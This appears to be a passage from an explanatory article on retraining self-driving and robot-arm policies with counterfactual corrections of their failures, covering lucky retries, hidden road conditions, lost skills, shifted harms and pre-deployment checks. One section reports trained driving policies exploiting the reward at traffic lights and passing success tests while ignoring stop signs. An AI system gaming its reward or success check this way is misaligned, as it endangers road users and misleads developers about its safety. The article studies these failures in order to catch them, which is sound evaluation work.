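| Favour actions with better estimated outcomes (RECAP) | 76.5% |
| Prefer the corrected run to the failed one (FlowPRO) | 71.9% |
| Prefer the corrected run, with additional imitation (DPO+SFT) | 63.1% |

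Corrections that worked when the planner carried them out can therefore still make a policy worse. The two preference methods fill in actions between the failed state and the successful run, and those actions may be physically impossible. Finding more successful corrections doesn't guarantee better training either, since FlowPRO did better with the data from the less efficient search (76.1%).

### Lucky retries and lessons from hindsight

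A retry can succeed by chance. With fresh noise, even an irrelevant change at the crossing, such as brighter headlights, appears to prevent the crash in 70% of runs, and 49% of such changes would pass both the retry and one verification run. *MAGMA-GEN* is also vulnerable to chance successes, because it accepts the best available action in a state if any continuation from that action succeeded.

The original failure can also be due to luck. In *CounterPlay*, the factual branch may reach the goal, and a retry can then still qualify as a correction by arriving earlier. Training on such a retry mainly rewards faster driving and has little to do with the original failure.

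Redrawing the noise does not help if the restored state contains something the agent cannot see. Of the 300 crashes in 1,000 approaches at speed, 180 happened on ice and 120 on dry road. For each crash, the evaluator restores the road surface, tries both braking and swerving, and keeps every retry that succeeds twice with all other noise redrawn.

| Lesson | From icy approaches | From dry approaches | Total |
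|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 180 × 0.60² = 65 | 120 × 0.975² = 114 | 179 |
| Swerve | 180 × 0.90² = 146 | 120 × 0.55² = 36 | 182 |

A vehicle without an ice sensor is trained on both corrections for the same recorded state. If it imitates each as often as it appears in the training data, it swerves about half the time and crashes on about 24% of approaches, compared with 10% if it always brakes. Requiring five successes instead of two would leave the proportions almost unchanged, because each rerun takes place on the same surface. *CounterPlay*'s verification resamples only the vehicles' actions, so it wouldn't detect this error either.

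### Corrections that depend on the simulator

A correction can also exploit a flaw in the simulator or in the test for success. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that their policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *CounterPlay* accepts a retry if the vehicle reaches its goal and nobody is harmed, so a retry that ignored a stop sign on an empty road would pass. Verification wouldn't catch it, because the second run has the same flaw. Distillation would then teach the policy to ignore the stop sign when driving in its normal style.

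The simulator can also be too reliable. In *MAGMA-GEN*, collecting training data without injected execution failures lowered the policy's recovery rate from 26.3% to 14.2%. On a real robot arm, the policy from the stronger version of the method succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for a policy trained on an expert model's runs and 11 for one trained on immediate corrections. These differences are too small to show that the advantage in simulation carries over to the real robot.

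### Tasks once solved and now lost

Training a policy on failures can make it worse at what it already did well. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) restored states in which a simulated robot arm was failing and had a person take over and finish the task. They trained the arm's policy on 2,320 of these recoveries, then tested it from new failure states and from the normal start of each task.

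| Training data | Success from failure states | Success from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Half recoveries, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |

The policy trained on recoveries did very well from the failure states, but from normal starts it did less than a third as well as before. Testing only the failure states would have missed this loss. Li and colleagues attribute part of it to the policy copying the human operator's slower movements, which made it run out of time. Mixing demonstrations into the training data reduced the loss, but this advantage almost disappeared under a stricter time limit. The experiment had one operator and one training run per method, so the exact figures could easily be different elsewhere.

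The losses in *CounterPlay* are much smaller. Of about 5,470 runs that the original policy completed, the retrained policy failed in about 270, while a policy given continued self-play instead failed in about 200. The retrained policy also succeeded in about 1,100 runs that the original policy had failed. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the new failures are crashes rather than timeouts.

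The published figures don't show how many of the 270 were collisions, but retraining caused some new collisions overall. The original policy caused a collision in 3.75% of runs, and retraining turned 38.9% of those into successes, which leaves 2.29%. The retrained policy caused collisions in 2.57% of runs, so at least 0.28% of runs, or about 22 in 8,000, had a collision only after retraining. Some or all of these runs may have timed out under the original policy.

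### Repairs that move the harm elsewhere

A vehicle can avoid its own accident by causing somebody else's. A retry that enters a junction more boldly, for example, may succeed only because another driver brakes in time. *CounterPlay*'s check on the other vehicles should remove the worst of these retries from the training data. But the check covers only individual retries up to the deadline, and the researchers did not measure how the retrained policy affected surrounding vehicles.

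Retraining can also reduce one kind of unsafe event while increasing another. The retrained vehicle left the road in 0.67% of runs, up from about 0.2% under the original policy. At-fault collisions dropped by more than this increase, so the combined rate still fell. Reporting only the collision rate would hide the increase, which matters where leaving the road is especially dangerous, such as beside a canal.

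### Checks before the new policy replaces the old one

Each of these problems requires a different check, and most of the checks are cheap compared with the training.

To guard against corrections that succeed only through luck or hindsight, the evaluator should rerun each correction several times and resample whatever the agent cannot observe, including the road surface. In the crossing example, braking succeeds in 90% of these runs, an irrelevant change in 70% and swerving in 62%. If a correction must succeed in at least nine of ten runs, braking passes about 74% of the time, the irrelevant change 15% and swerving 6%. The evaluator should also rerun the original action equally often, and discard the correction if the original action does nearly as well.

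To catch corrections that rely on simulator quirks, the evaluator can repeat accepted corrections with slightly different friction, delays and behaviour of other drivers, or in another simulator. A correction that works only with one exact setting is suspect. People should also watch a sample of the corrections, because automatic tests cannot check rules that nobody programmed, such as stopping at a stop sign.

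To find tasks that the new policy can no longer do, the developer should set aside episodes that the old policy completed safely and run the new policy on all of them. Lost tasks and repaired failures should be counted separately, since average performance can rise even when the policy loses an essential skill. Keeping ordinary episodes in the training data helps prevent such losses. RARE reserves part of its weighting for normal starting states for this reason, and *CounterPlay* continues self-play alongside distillation.

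To detect harm that has shifted from one kind of accident or road user to another, the evaluator should count every collision and every departure from the road, for all road users and regardless of fault. This count has to come from the retrained policy, because checks on individual retries don't show how the corrections will affect the policy's behavior in other situations.

Finally, the developer has to repeat the whole evaluation on the new policy, using new episodes and the same pass threshold as before, because retraining may also change the policy's behavior in states that nobody replayed. Suppose retraining prevents 200 crashes in every 1,000 approaches to an icy crossing, but the vehicle now also brakes for no reason on open roads, and 1 in 100 of these incidents causes a rear-end collision. If the vehicle brakes this way 20,000 times for every 1,000 approaches, it causes 200 new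 collisions, as many as the crashes it prevents. Replaying the original crashes would not reveal these collisions, because none of those crashes happened on an open road.

The repeated evaluation should also include a policy that received the same amount of ordinary training. In *CounterPlay*, this comparison showed that continued self-play reduced at-fault collisions further in the normal setting. If the new policy fails the evaluation, its accidents can provide rewind points for another round of corrections.
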